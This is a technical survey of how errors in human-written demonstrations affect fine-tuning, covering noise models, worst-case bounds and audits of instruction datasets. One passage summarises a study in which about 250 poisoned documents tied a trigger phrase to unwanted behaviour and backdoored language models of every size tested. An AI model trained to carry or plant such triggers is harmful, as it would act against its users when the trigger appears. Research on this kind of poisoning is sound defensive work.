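Two datasets both have an overall error rate of 20%. In the first, the errors are spread evenly, so each prompt has a 20% chance of a wrong answer. In the second, all the errors fall on the quarter of prompts that contain tables with the heading "in thousands". Four in five contractors overlook the heading and write 870 where the answer is 870,000, so these prompts have an 80% error rate. The table below gives the share of wrong answers from a model that has learned each distribution exactly.

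| Errors in the demonstrations | Sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding | Held-out demonstrations that greedy decoding matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every prompt | 20% | 5.9% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% on a quarter of prompts | 20% | 23.5% | 25% | 95% |

Greedy decoding removes every error when errors are spread evenly across prompts, but it produces more errors when they are concentrated on certain prompts, because it discards the correct answers that one contractor in five gave.

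The usual measures of training progress are better for the dataset that produces the worse model. The model trained on concentrated errors errs on a quarter of prompts but matches 95% of held-out demonstrations, while the model trained on independent errors never errs but matches only 80%. The lowest achievable log loss is also smaller when errors are concentrated, about 0.13 per answer compared with 0.50, because contractors who share a mistake are more predictable than contractors who make independent ones.

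The earlier formula explains this reversal. On the table prompts, 1 − 2η(x) is −0.6, so a rule that departs from the target there has a lower disagreement rate than the target itself. These prompts are a quarter of the total, so copying the common mistake on all of them lowers the disagreement rate by 15 points, from 20% to 5%.

More data does not help. A single recorded answer to a table prompt is correct 20% of the time, but the majority of nine is correct only about 2% of the time. A small dataset might even produce a better model. If the other prompts include tables in millions, and contractors read those headings correctly, a model that has seen few tables in thousands might read their headings correctly too. More demonstrations of tables in thousands would teach it the contractors' error.

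Zhu and colleagues derived a general limit from this. Suppose the usual label may be wrong on a share s of inputs, and there are K possible labels. Without further assumptions, any learner that sees only the noisy labels can have an expected error of at least s(K − 1)/K, however many examples it receives. If s is 25%, this limit is 12.5% with two labels and nearly 25% with many.

When a prompt has more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than each wrong one, as under random noise, so a prompt can stay on the right side of the threshold even if most of its demonstrations are wrong. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many prompts have crossed the threshold. With two possible answers per prompt and 20% of demonstrations wrong, anywhere from zero to almost 40% of prompts could have crossed it. In the image data with 40% wrong labels, Zhu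 and colleagues estimated that the most common label for an image was wrong for at most 4% of images.

### Why demonstrations alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose a developer sees only the demonstrations, where 80% of the answers to table prompts are 870 and 20% are 870,000. The heading may apply and most contractors overlooked it, or it may be left over from another table and a careful minority applied it by mistake. Both explanations predict the same data, so any training method will produce the same model in both cases, and that model's preferred answer will be wrong in one of them.

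Bounded noise settles the question by assumption, since it rules out an error rate of 80% on any prompt. With two labels, almost any data will satisfy this assumption if the developer defines the more common answer on each prompt as correct. The assumption becomes testable only when the developer also restricts which target rules are possible.

Some algorithms test whether the data fit bounded noise. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) presents an efficient test for halfspaces with a threshold of zero and Gaussian inputs, and *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers other thresholds. If the data pass, the learned rule very probably has close to the lowest possible disagreement rate with the labels. But the data will also pass if the contractors' shared mistake follows a linear rule, because they then fit bounded noise around that mistaken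 rule.

The same difficulty can arise even when errors do not depend on the input. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves that when each label can have its own unknown error rate, the best rule can be identified from noisy data only if there are two labels and both are equally common.

Suppose a developer knows that 80% of summaries are sound and sees that checkers approve 84%. The checkers might approve 90% of sound summaries and 60% of faulty ones, or all of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. If they approve 70% of summaries of a certain type, the chance that a summary of that type is sound is about 33% under the first pair of rates and 62.5% under the second. The best verdict is therefore "faulty" under the first pair and "sound" under the second, and the developer can't tell from the approvals which pair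 is correct.

To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs information from outside the demonstrations, such as the error rate. If the developer knows that contractors write 870,000 only 20% of the time when it is correct and never when it is wrong, forward correction can recover the right answer even though the error rate is above one half.

Demonstrators with different training can also help the developer find prompts where errors concentrate. If accountants usually write 870,000 and general contractors usually write 870, the developer knows that the prompts need attention, but not which group is right.

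The most direct evidence is a set of answers that someone has verified against the source. If a model errs on a quarter of prompts, checking its answers to ten random prompts will expose at least one error about 94% of the time. Correcting the whole group takes more work, because the checker must notice that the errors all involve tables in thousands. The checker must also avoid the contractors' mistake, since someone who overlooks the heading will approve every answer of 870.

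## What is guaranteed when errors can be arbitrary?

A developer may know how many demonstrations are wrong without knowing which prompts they affect. A spot check might find errors in 5% of answers but be too small to show whether contractors share a mistake on some rare kind of prompt. Learning theorists model this situation as adversarial noise, which limits only the share of bad examples. Guarantees are still possible but weaker than under random or bounded noise. More data no longer drives the error to zero, and the lowest guaranteed error is roughly one to two times the share of bad examples.

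### What the adversary controls

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. Each time the learner asks for an example, an adversary supplies it with probability η, choosing any input and any label. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li give this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target rule, the distribution of inputs and the learner's internal state, but it cannot choose which examples to replace.

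In the nasty noise model of *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999), the adversary also chooses which examples to replace, up to a share of about η, after seeing the whole clean sample. It can therefore remove the genuine examples that would have been most useful to the learner.

In agnostic learning, the examples come from an arbitrary joint distribution over inputs and labels, so perhaps no rule available to the learner fits the labels well. To compare this model with the other two, suppose that a target rule exists and that an adversary has changed the labels on a share η of the inputs without changing the inputs.

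Learning theory already requires algorithms to work for any distribution of inputs, and Kearns and Li thought it odd to require this while assuming that errors are predictable. In practice, faulty equipment may fail rarely but corrupt the data unpredictably when it does, so they assumed very little about errors.

### The limit under malicious noise

Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the malicious noise rate reaches

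η = ε/(1 + ε)

Their proof uses the method of induced distributions, in which an adversary makes two different targets produce identical data. Diochnos gives a short version that needs only two inputs.

Let one input be an ordinary prompt and the other a table prompt with the heading "in thousands". Two candidate rules agree about the ordinary prompt. For the table prompt, one rule gives 870,000 and the other 870. Suppose that the table prompt makes up a share ε of real prompts, so a learner that answers it wrongly has an error of at least ε. Whenever the adversary gets to supply an example, it supplies the table prompt with the wrong answer. The learner then sees three kinds of example:

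| Example | Probability | With ε = 10% and η = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, right answer | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | 81.8% |
| Table prompt, right answer | (1 − η)ε | 9.1% |
| Table prompt, wrong answer | η | 9.1% |

The last two probabilities are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). The learner then sees 870 and 870,000 equally often, whichever rule is true. Because the data have the same distribution in both cases, a learner that very probably picks the right rule in one will very probably pick the wrong rule in the other. More examples or computing time can't help. At higher noise rates, the adversary can use the surplus to supply genuine examples.

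Solving the equation for ε gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee at a given noise rate, η/(1 − η). With 1% malicious examples, the limit is 1.01%, and with 10%, it is 11.1%. At a noise rate of one third, it reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The adversary's power comes from choosing inputs. In the example, table prompts make up 10% of real prompts but 18% of the training data, because every example the adversary controls is a table prompt. If it could change only the labels of randomly selected examples, as in Sloan's model, the learner could reach any accuracy at any noise rate below one half.

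Diochnos proves this by imagining that random noise first flips every label the adversary controls, and the adversary then restores some of them. Each restored label removes one disagreement with the target rule and at most one with any other rule. The target's lead therefore never shrinks, so a sample large enough for random noise is also large enough for this adversary.

### The limit under nasty noise

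An adversary who picks its examples can do about twice as much damage. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) summarises the proof by Bshouty and colleagues. Suppose the two rules again differ only on the table prompt, which now makes up a share 2η of all prompts. The adversary changes the answer in half of the table examples, which uses up its allowance of η. Both answers are then equally common whichever rule is true, and a learner that always gives the same answer to the table prompt has an error of 2η in one of the two cases.

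With 10% of the examples corrupted, the limit is therefore 20%, compared with 11.1% under malicious noise. A malicious adversary controls a random tenth of the data, so nine tenths of the genuine table examples remain, and it must add an equal number of false ones. The nasty adversary can turn genuine examples into false ones directly. Because it changes only labels here, the same argument sets a limit of 2η for agnostic learning.

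The attack can work even when no single prompt recurs many times. In an example from Diochnos, the inputs are strings of bits, and a rule's answer depends only on how many ones the string contains. The adversary groups strings by their number of ones, picks several groups with a combined probability of at least ε, and flips just over half of the labels in each. A budget slightly above ε/2 is enough to give the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels an error of at least ε.

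*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models for learners with limited computing time. If an efficient algorithm works for every distribution of inputs and reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, it can be converted into an efficient algorithm with error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. For η = 10% and ε = 11.1%, that comes to 20%, which is the nasty-noise limit. The conversion works because deleting examples amounts to changing the distribution of inputs, and the algorithm can handle any distribution.

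If an algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, nasty noise can be much harder to handle than malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues constructed rules that contain a hidden key, which the learner has to recover from the labels. A malicious adversary can place a false example beside a genuine one, but the learner can tell from the contradiction that this part of the key is unreliable. A nasty adversary can replace the genuine example, so the learner sees no contradiction and can't tell that the remaining example is false. For any factor r, there are rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

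The gap between malicious and nasty adversaries is at most about a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs of examples. Against such an algorithm, a malicious adversary can use one example to cancel a genuine one and a second to replace it, while a nasty adversary needs only one example to do the same.

### Allowing random answers

All these limits assume the learner gives each input one fixed answer. In the two-rule examples, a learner could instead toss a coin each time to answer the table prompt. It would then be wrong on half of those prompts under either rule, which halves its worst-case error. Blanc proved how far this idea extends to other sets of rules. The table shows the lowest error a learner can approach with enough data when η is 10%.

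| Type of noise | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty | 20% | 15% |
| Nasty, with a known distribution of inputs | 20% | 10% |
| Agnostic | 20% | 10% |

Knowing the distribution of inputs helps because the learner can detect when some inputs are more common in the training data than they should be. A trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs is enough for this. A developer with a clean log of users' prompts has something similar, and could use it to see that table prompts are nearly twice as common in the demonstrations as in real use.

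Sampling has the same advantage over greedy decoding in the worst case. A model that has learned the demonstrators' distribution exactly will, when it samples, err at their rate η, however the errors are spread across prompts. With greedy decoding, the same model can err on a fraction of prompts close to 2η.

### What an agnostic guarantee promises

An agnostic learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best rule in its class. If that rule disagrees with 12% of the labels, the learner will find one that disagrees with at most 12% + ε. This guarantee requires no assumption about the labels and no more examples than Angluin and Laird's bound gives for a noise rate of zero.

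However, "best" is measured against the recorded labels. In the earlier dataset, where most contractors misread tables with figures in thousands, the target rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, while a rule that copies the mistake disagrees with only 5%. A successful agnostic learner must get close to 5% disagreement, so it has to copy the mistake on most of the table prompts.

The guarantee still puts a ceiling on the damage. A rule can differ from the target only where it disagrees with the recorded label or where that label is wrong, so

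error ≤ disagreement with the labels + η

The target disagrees with at most a share η of the labels, so the best rule does too. The best rule's error is therefore at most 2η. In the table example, 5% plus 20% gives 25%, which is the error of a rule that copies the mistake. The argument works for any number of labels, so it also covers prompts with many possible answers, provided that one of them is right.

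### Why efficient agnostic learning is hard

A halfspace is easy to learn from clean labels. Each example puts a linear constraint on the weights, and standard methods can find weights that satisfy every constraint. If some labels are wrong, there may be no such weights, and the learner has to drop some constraints. The number of sets of constraints it could drop grows exponentially with the number of examples.

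The same difficulty arises for the simpler rules in Angluin and Laird's NP-hardness result, which accept an input if it has every feature on some list. Diochnos shows why using the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. On a road map, this is the problem of finding the smallest set of junctions that includes at least one end of every road.

Vertex cover can be turned into a learning problem with one feature per junction. Each junction gets one positive example that lacks only that junction's feature. Each road gets a negative example that lacks the features of the two junctions at its ends, repeated more times than there are junctions. Each feature on the rule's list of required features adds one disagreement, and leaving out both ends of a road adds more disagreements than listing every feature. The rule with the fewest disagreements therefore lists the smallest set of junctions that includes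 an end of every road, so an efficient method for finding that rule would also solve vertex cover efficiently.

Halfspaces are no easier. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) credits two papers from 2006 with proving that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that does even slightly better than guessing. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, it is hard even to distinguish data that some halfspace fits almost perfectly from data that no halfspace fits much better than a coin toss.

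These results don't rule out a learner that outputs some other kind of rule and predicts just as well. Nobody knows how to rule that out using NP-hardness, so theorists turned to assumptions from cryptography. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) assumes, as designers of encryption systems do, that certain problems about grids of points in high dimensions are hard. Under that assumption, no efficient learner can guarantee an error noticeably below one half, whatever kind of rule it outputs. Under bounded noise, by contrast, an efficient algorithm can at least reach a disagreement rate of η + ε.

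Gaussian inputs make the problem somewhat easier. In d dimensions, an algorithm can then come within α of the best halfspace's error, but its running time grows like d raised to a power of order 1/α², so halving α roughly quadruples the exponent. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) describes this running time as essentially optimal. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a similar hardness result for halfspaces with a threshold of zero.

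These results explain why no general theorem guarantees that an efficient training method will find the best available rule. They do not prove that fine-tuning fails on real text, which nobody designed to be difficult.

### Are contractors adversaries?

The upper bounds assume nothing about the cause of an error, so they also apply to contractors, who don't see the whole dataset or choose their mistakes to do the most harm. If at most 5% of answers are wrong for any reason, a learner that finds the rule disagreeing with the fewest answers will have an error of at most about 10%, given enough data.

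The lower bounds show only that some pattern of errors does that much damage. Scattered errors do far less. But people can come close to the worst pattern without meaning to if a narrow majority of them makes the same mistake on every prompt where errors occur.

Malicious noise also allows for corrupted inputs, which label noise does not. This suits written answers because a miscopied figure becomes part of the input for every later token. But these theorems assume that the learner sees both positive and negative examples, and Kearns and Li's limits are stricter when it sees only positive ones.

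Some people deliberately corrupt training data, and experiments on such attacks raise the question of whether the share of bad examples is the right quantity to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes on data containing documents that linked a trigger phrase to unwanted behaviour. About 250 such documents were enough to teach every model this link, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended on the number of bad examples rather than their share.

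This doesn't contradict the theorems, which limit the average error over all inputs. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the attack barely changes that average. Nearly all the training examples that do contain the trigger are bad, and adding clean data without the trigger doesn't change that proportion.

Honest mistakes on a rare topic can work the same way. Suppose 30 of 10,000 demonstrations involve tables with figures in thousands, and contractors misread the heading in 25 of them. Only 0.25% of the dataset is wrong, but a model that fits those 30 examples will usually make the same mistake, and another 100,000 demonstrations on other topics may do little to correct it.

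## What errors do human demonstrations contain?

The appropriate noise model for a set of demonstrations depends on where the errors fall and whether different people make the same ones. Published audits of instruction data seldom report either. Many examine answers that no person wrote, and none of the audits described here estimates an error rate from a random sample of human-written demonstrations. The best measurements of human error come from labelling tasks, in which several people answer the same question.

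### Answers written by scripts and models

Only some instruction data is written by people specifically for instruction tuning. Developers also use scripts to insert examples from older labelled datasets into templates, and they prompt language models to generate whole datasets. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in two datasets converted by scripts and one written by a language model.

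Super-Natural Instructions (SNI) is a converted dataset with more than 1,600 tasks. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared each task before and after its final round of peer review and found that at least one answer had changed in 455 tasks. In 17 of these, three expert judges agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples contained an error. These 17 tasks supplied 585 faulty examples, of which 64 had formatting errors and nearly all the others had wrong answers. In one example, a flipped label marks two sentences about different stock indexes as paraphrases.

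The other converted dataset was the Public Pool of Prompts (P3). The researchers ranked its tasks by how improbable the answers were according to a model, then inspected the 20 most suspicious tasks. They found empty answers, wrong answers and prompts that ended before the necessary information. For their benchmark, they corrected these errors and planted artificial ones of similar kinds, so their count of 12,237 faulty P3 examples doesn't show how common natural errors are.

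Errors in converted datasets often affect a large share of a task's examples. If a script reverses every label in a task, the error rate η(x) is 100% for every prompt in that task.

A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote all 52,000 examples in the third dataset, Alpaca, and volunteers later corrected some of them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 original examples that were missing from the corrected version and paired each with a similar example from that version. Three judges, who didn't know which example was which, looked for pairs in which an error made one example clearly worse. They agreed on 146 faulty examples, which the table sorts into the six categories used for all three datasets.

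| Category | Example | Faulty examples in the Alpaca sample |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The answer repeats the instruction | 77 |
| Needs images or tools | The prompt asks for a summary of a news article but gives only its web address | 29 |
| Facts and mathematics | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 is given as 6.4 instead of 6.8 | 14 |
| Incorrect output | The answer is code for computing an average instead of the average | 13 |
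| Underspecified input | The prompt asks for fruits in three categories without naming the categories | 13 |
| Formatting | Spaces between words are missing | 0 |

Only the 27 examples with incorrect output, false facts or bad arithmetic resemble the wrong labels of classical theory. In another 42, the prompt is flawed, and a good answer would point out what is missing. The sample also can't provide an error rate for Alpaca, because it contains only examples that the volunteers had already removed or changed.

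Error rates in model-written data vary too widely to be a guide to human demonstrations. *Quality Matters* (2024) used automatic checks on two datasets for teaching models to use software tools, and found wrongly specified parameters in over a third of the examples in each. *QUEST* (2026) reports that when people audited 200 synthetic research tasks, chosen at random after heavy filtering, 96–99% passed each check of the tasks, questions and grading rubrics. Error rates in model-written data can also depend on the type of prompt. *Under the Surface* (2024) found higher rates on closed questions, which have definite answers, than on open ones.

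### Answers written by people

In March and April 2023, employees of the software company Databricks wrote databricks-dolly-15k, a dataset of more than 15,000 records usually called Dolly. Databricks told them not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia. The company warns in its model card that the data "may contain typos and factual errors".

A corrected version, Argilla's *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-multilingual*, includes about 400 records (2.7% of the dataset) that people edited by hand. This percentage isn't an error rate, because Argilla also asked its editors to make answers concise and to rewrite instructions that did not fit their category.

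He, Garg and Mueller, in *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, used a language model to score how trustworthy each Dolly answer was, and published some of the lowest-scoring ones. They work for Cleanlab, which sells the scoring tool. One Dolly writer had given Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil. Another, asked to pick the earliest-born person from a list, chose the first person listed, born in 1960, over someone born in 1958. These examples show that such errors exist but not how common they are, because He and colleagues examined only the answers their tool flagged.

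Some of their corrections are doubtful. When asked when "the world" celebrates Hindi Diwas (Hindi Day), an employee had answered 10 January. They changed this to 14 September, the date of India's national Hindi Day, but World Hindi Day is on 10 January. They also replaced the Brazilian aviator Santos Dumont with the Wright brothers as inventor of the airplane. Most historians would agree with that change, but many Brazilians would dispute it.

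*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages, of which only 8,576 are synthetic. Volunteers wrote the rest, and more than 13,500 people contributed to the dataset. Many prompts have several replies, which other volunteers ranked. These volunteers also rated messages for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and humour. None of the rating scales measured factual accuracy, so a low rank may mean that a reply is false, dull or merely shorter than the others. A small number of very active users also wrote a significant part of the dataset, so one person's misconceptions can recur in many conversations.

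*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence of how much reviewers overlook. The OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of answers, and ran it on a large share of the ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers they reviewed.

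Models probably wrote most of those answers, since almost all the study's data came from a process in which contractors rate model outputs. The figures therefore measure what human reviewers miss, not how often human writers err. The 24% also applies only to answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and CriticGPT sometimes invents problems, which could mislead a reviewer. Even so, the gap suggests that a second unaided reader will miss many of the flaws that the first one missed, so an audit that relies on two people agreeing may undercount errors.

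### How the mistakes arise

Isolated slips come closest to random noise, because few other people would make the same slip on the same prompt. In Dolly, one employee listed "snack" instead of "snake" among the reptiles, and another answered "Irag" instead of "Iraq".

But some texts make a particular mistake more likely. In one Dolly passage, Memphis is described as the largest city on the Mississippi but only the third-largest metropolitan area, behind Saint Louis and the Twin Cities. The employee was asked for the largest city on the river and answered Saint Louis. Another hurried reader could easily confuse cities with metropolitan areas too.

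Workers may rush because of pay as well as carelessness, since those paid per item earn more by working faster. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* that some crowd workers spent unreasonably little time on each text and often disagreed with both experts and other workers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt studied time-pressed annotators directly, as discussed later under unreliable feedback.

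More time does not make up for missing knowledge. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than CriticGPT. The researchers attributed this mainly to how short the reviews were, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

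Writers with similar backgrounds probably have similar gaps in their knowledge. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew (*Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023) that the employees who wrote Dolly's data included "very few doctors, very few musicians". A medical misconception common among software employees could therefore be the usual answer in Dolly, even if many more of them contributed answers.

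Annotators who paste in a model's answers can also produce shared errors. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers to summarise abstracts, and estimated from keystroke records and a classifier that 33–46% of the workers used language models. Using a model doesn't necessarily raise the error rate. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found ChatGPT about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling tweets and news articles. But ChatGPT agreed with itself more often than the workers agreed with one another. If many annotators paste answers from the same model, they may make fewer errors but will tend to make the same ones.

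A faulty prompt can make any answer look wrong. One Dolly prompt asks which states are in the Eastern or Central time zones without listing any states, and the answer is just a list of states that probably belonged in the prompt. A model trained on such records learns to supply missing information instead of asking for it.

Incomplete answers are harder to describe as label noise. If a writer correctly gives three of five required steps and then stops, every word is right, and the only wrong token may be the marker that ends the answer. If most writers stop early, a model trained on their answers will usually stop early too.

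### What agreement between people can reveal

To estimate η(x) for one prompt, a researcher needs several people's answers to it and a reliable way to grade them. Even then, small groups give only rough estimates. If 40% of contractors would answer a prompt wrongly, a majority of five randomly chosen contractors will be wrong 32% of the time, making the prompt appear to cross the one-half threshold. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 65 answers.

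Agreement figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's outputs agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer and everyone erred independently at the same rate, that would imply an error rate of about 16%. But differences of taste could produce the same level of agreement without any errors, and shared mistakes would raise agreement.

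Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 graduate students to judge model-written answers from 720 conversations, with two students for each conversation. The students first rated answers separately and later chose between pairs. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. Most of the conversations that caused strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other.

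Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task format and the choice of annotators than on the individual conversation. If so, η(x) depends partly on how the developer asks for answers. With only two annotators per conversation, though, chance alone would make the two sets of disputed items differ considerably.

Agreement also depends on how carefully people work. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which five crowd workers checked each review whose label a program had flagged as suspicious. After they added safeguards against careless and fraudulent work, kappa rose from 0.13 to 0.46 for film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 for product reviews.

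Even with those safeguards, the workers sometimes disagreed. Of 1,310 suspicious film reviews, a majority of workers upheld the original label for 769 and agreed on a different one for 183. They reached no majority for the other 358. Some of these reviews may be mixed, in which case neither "positive" nor "negative" is a mistake.

### Reproducing human errors

Most experiments on noisy labels use errors that a program inserts at random. Chong and colleagues instead built noisy datasets from real disagreements between people, in three ways. They replaced some final labels with those of dissenting annotators, adopted all the dissenting labels of randomly chosen workers, or replaced expert labels with the crowd's majority label wherever the two differed.

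For the last method they used 1,827 tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech (such as noun or verb). A crowd later labelled the same words, and its majority label differed from the experts' on 20.46% of them. Some of these majorities may be wrong only because few people voted, and grammatical categories depend partly on conventions that crowd workers may not know. Still, the rate is far above the 4% that Zhu and colleagues estimated as the maximum for their image labels, so the majority label is evidently wrong much more often on some tasks than on others.

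The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on the noisy labels. When they inserted errors uniformly, its accuracy on clean labels stayed high even with 20% noise. As they increased the share of human errors, accuracy fell roughly in proportion. Two of their results match the earlier comparison between scattered and concentrated errors:

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy measured on noisy labels | Accuracy on expert labels |
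|---|---|---|
| 5%, from dissent among workers | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| 20.46%, from crowd majorities | 89.3% | 82.0% |

The two models appear equally accurate when tested on noisy labels, because the second is marked correct when it repeats the crowd's mistakes. The noise rates also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shared errors.

Human errors are also harder to detect than artificial ones. Chong and colleagues found that a trained model's loss is distinctively high on uniformly random errors, but its losses on human errors overlap with those on correct labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues saw a similar difference in instruction data. Their best detector beat random ordering by 34 percentage points on the errors they planted in P3, but by only 13 points on natural errors in SNI and 10 in Alpaca. Filtering out improbable answers may therefore remove scattered slips but leave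 the most plausible mistakes.

### Modelling who is reliable

If a few people make most of the errors, a developer can try to learn whom to trust. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) give each annotator an expertise value β between 0 and 1. For a task with K possible labels, they model the probability that an annotator gives label y to prompt x as

β · p(y | x) + (1 − β)/K

where p(y | x) is the language model's own probability for that label. An annotator with β = 1 always follows the model's distribution, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. Training estimates every β along with the model, using only the labels and a record of who gave them. This is forward correction with a separate, very simple noise matrix for each person.

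Real annotators vary enough in accuracy for REALM to help. Among 4,048 crowd workers who judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. Ghiasvand and colleagues trained on labels from the 150 least and 150 most accurate workers, which exaggerates the usual spread. With one label per comment, REALM raised their medium-sized model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. It made almost no difference on a dataset labeled by trained raters who were similar to each other in quality.

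The formula does not fit every unreliable worker. With two labels, even a worker who guesses is right half the time, so an agreement rate of 9% needs another explanation. The worker may have reversed the labels or judged very few comments.

REALM also assumes that a person is equally reliable on every prompt within a task. It could learn to discount the answers of a contractor who is careless everywhere, but not those of one who errs only on tables with figures in thousands. The researchers tested systematic errors, but gave each simulated annotator a different fixed pattern of mistakes, so the results don't show what happens when most annotators share one. REALM also needs a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't yet apply to freely written answers.

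### Matching errors to noise models

In the table below, an error is systematic if demonstrators share it, so that the same wrong answer is the usual one on some prompts. When there are two possible answers, the error rate on those prompts exceeds the one-half limit, so only the guarantees for adversarial noise still apply.

Any measurements in the last column come from labelling tasks, converted datasets or a summarisation task. Whether they apply to other human-written demonstrations is a matter of judgement.

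| Type of error | Closest noise model | Assumption it breaks | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated slip | Random | None, if slips are equally likely on every prompt | Judgement, from examples in Dolly |
| Misreading of a confusing text | Bounded, or systematic if most people misread it | Equal rates | Measurement by Chong and colleagues that human errors depend on the text |
| Careless or guessing annotator | Random, if prompts are shared out at random | Equal rates across people | Measurement of accuracy by Ghiasvand and colleagues; judgement that such people guess |
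| Gap in expertise | Bounded, or systematic where few writers know the subject | Equal rates, and sometimes the one-half limit | Judgement |
| Shared misconception | Systematic | One-half limit | Measurement of wrong crowd majorities by Chong and colleagues; judgement about their cause |
| Faulty conversion script | Systematic | Independence and the one-half limit | Measurement in SNI by Weber-Genzel and colleagues |
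| Pasted model output | Systematic wherever the model errs | Independence | Measurement of model use by Veselovsky and colleagues; judgement about the errors |
| Incomplete answer | Systematic, if most writers stop early | One-half limit, and sometimes a single right answer | Judgement |
| Ambiguous instruction | None | A single right answer | Measurement of missing majorities by Chong and colleagues; judgement that ambiguity caused them |
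| Trolling or sabotage | Adversarial | Independence and the one-half limit | Judgement |

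## Does noise tolerance survive in long answers?

A learner needs few extra examples to tolerate random errors in single labels. A noise rate of 1% raises the number of examples in Angluin and Laird's bound by only about 4%. A written answer, however, is a sequence of choices, and each one depends on the text before it. If a contractor makes a mistake early in a long solution, the rest may follow from it. When errors carry through, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

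Suppose an answer has H successive steps, each independently wrong with probability η. A share (1 − η)^H of the demonstrations then contains no error. With 500 steps, about 0.7% of demonstrations are error-free if the noise rate is 1% per step, and about 61% are if it is 0.1%.

For small η, the share of clean answers depends almost entirely on ηH, the expected number of errors per answer. A 50-step answer with a 1% error rate per step is about as likely to be clean as a 500-step answer with a 0.1% rate. So it matters little whether a step is a token or a line of working, as long as η is measured in the same unit.

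### Length costs nothing when demonstrations are clean

SFT is a form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's sequence of actions. Researchers long believed that plain imitation gets much harder as sequences get longer, even if the expert never errs. A learner that makes one mistake may reach a situation that no demonstration covers, and then go wrong at every later step. In a sequence of H steps, the learner has H chances to make its first mistake and can go wrong on up to H steps after it, so the total loss can grow with H².

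Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that log loss avoids this problem under fairly general conditions. For an expert that always gives the same answer to a prompt, they showed that with probability at least 1 − δ

regret ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate models and R the highest total reward an answer can earn. If a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer 0, then R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the answer length H. With a million candidate models and δ = 0.01, about 3,060 demonstrations are enough to keep regret below 0.05 for both 5-step and 500-step answers.

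The proof uses whole answers instead of single steps. An answer's log loss is the sum of its token losses, so minimising it also fits the probability of each complete answer. Until the model first departs from the expert's answer, both have written the same text. The chance that the model departs somewhere is therefore the same along the expert's demonstrations as along the model's own output. A departure lowers the total reward by at most R, however many steps remain.

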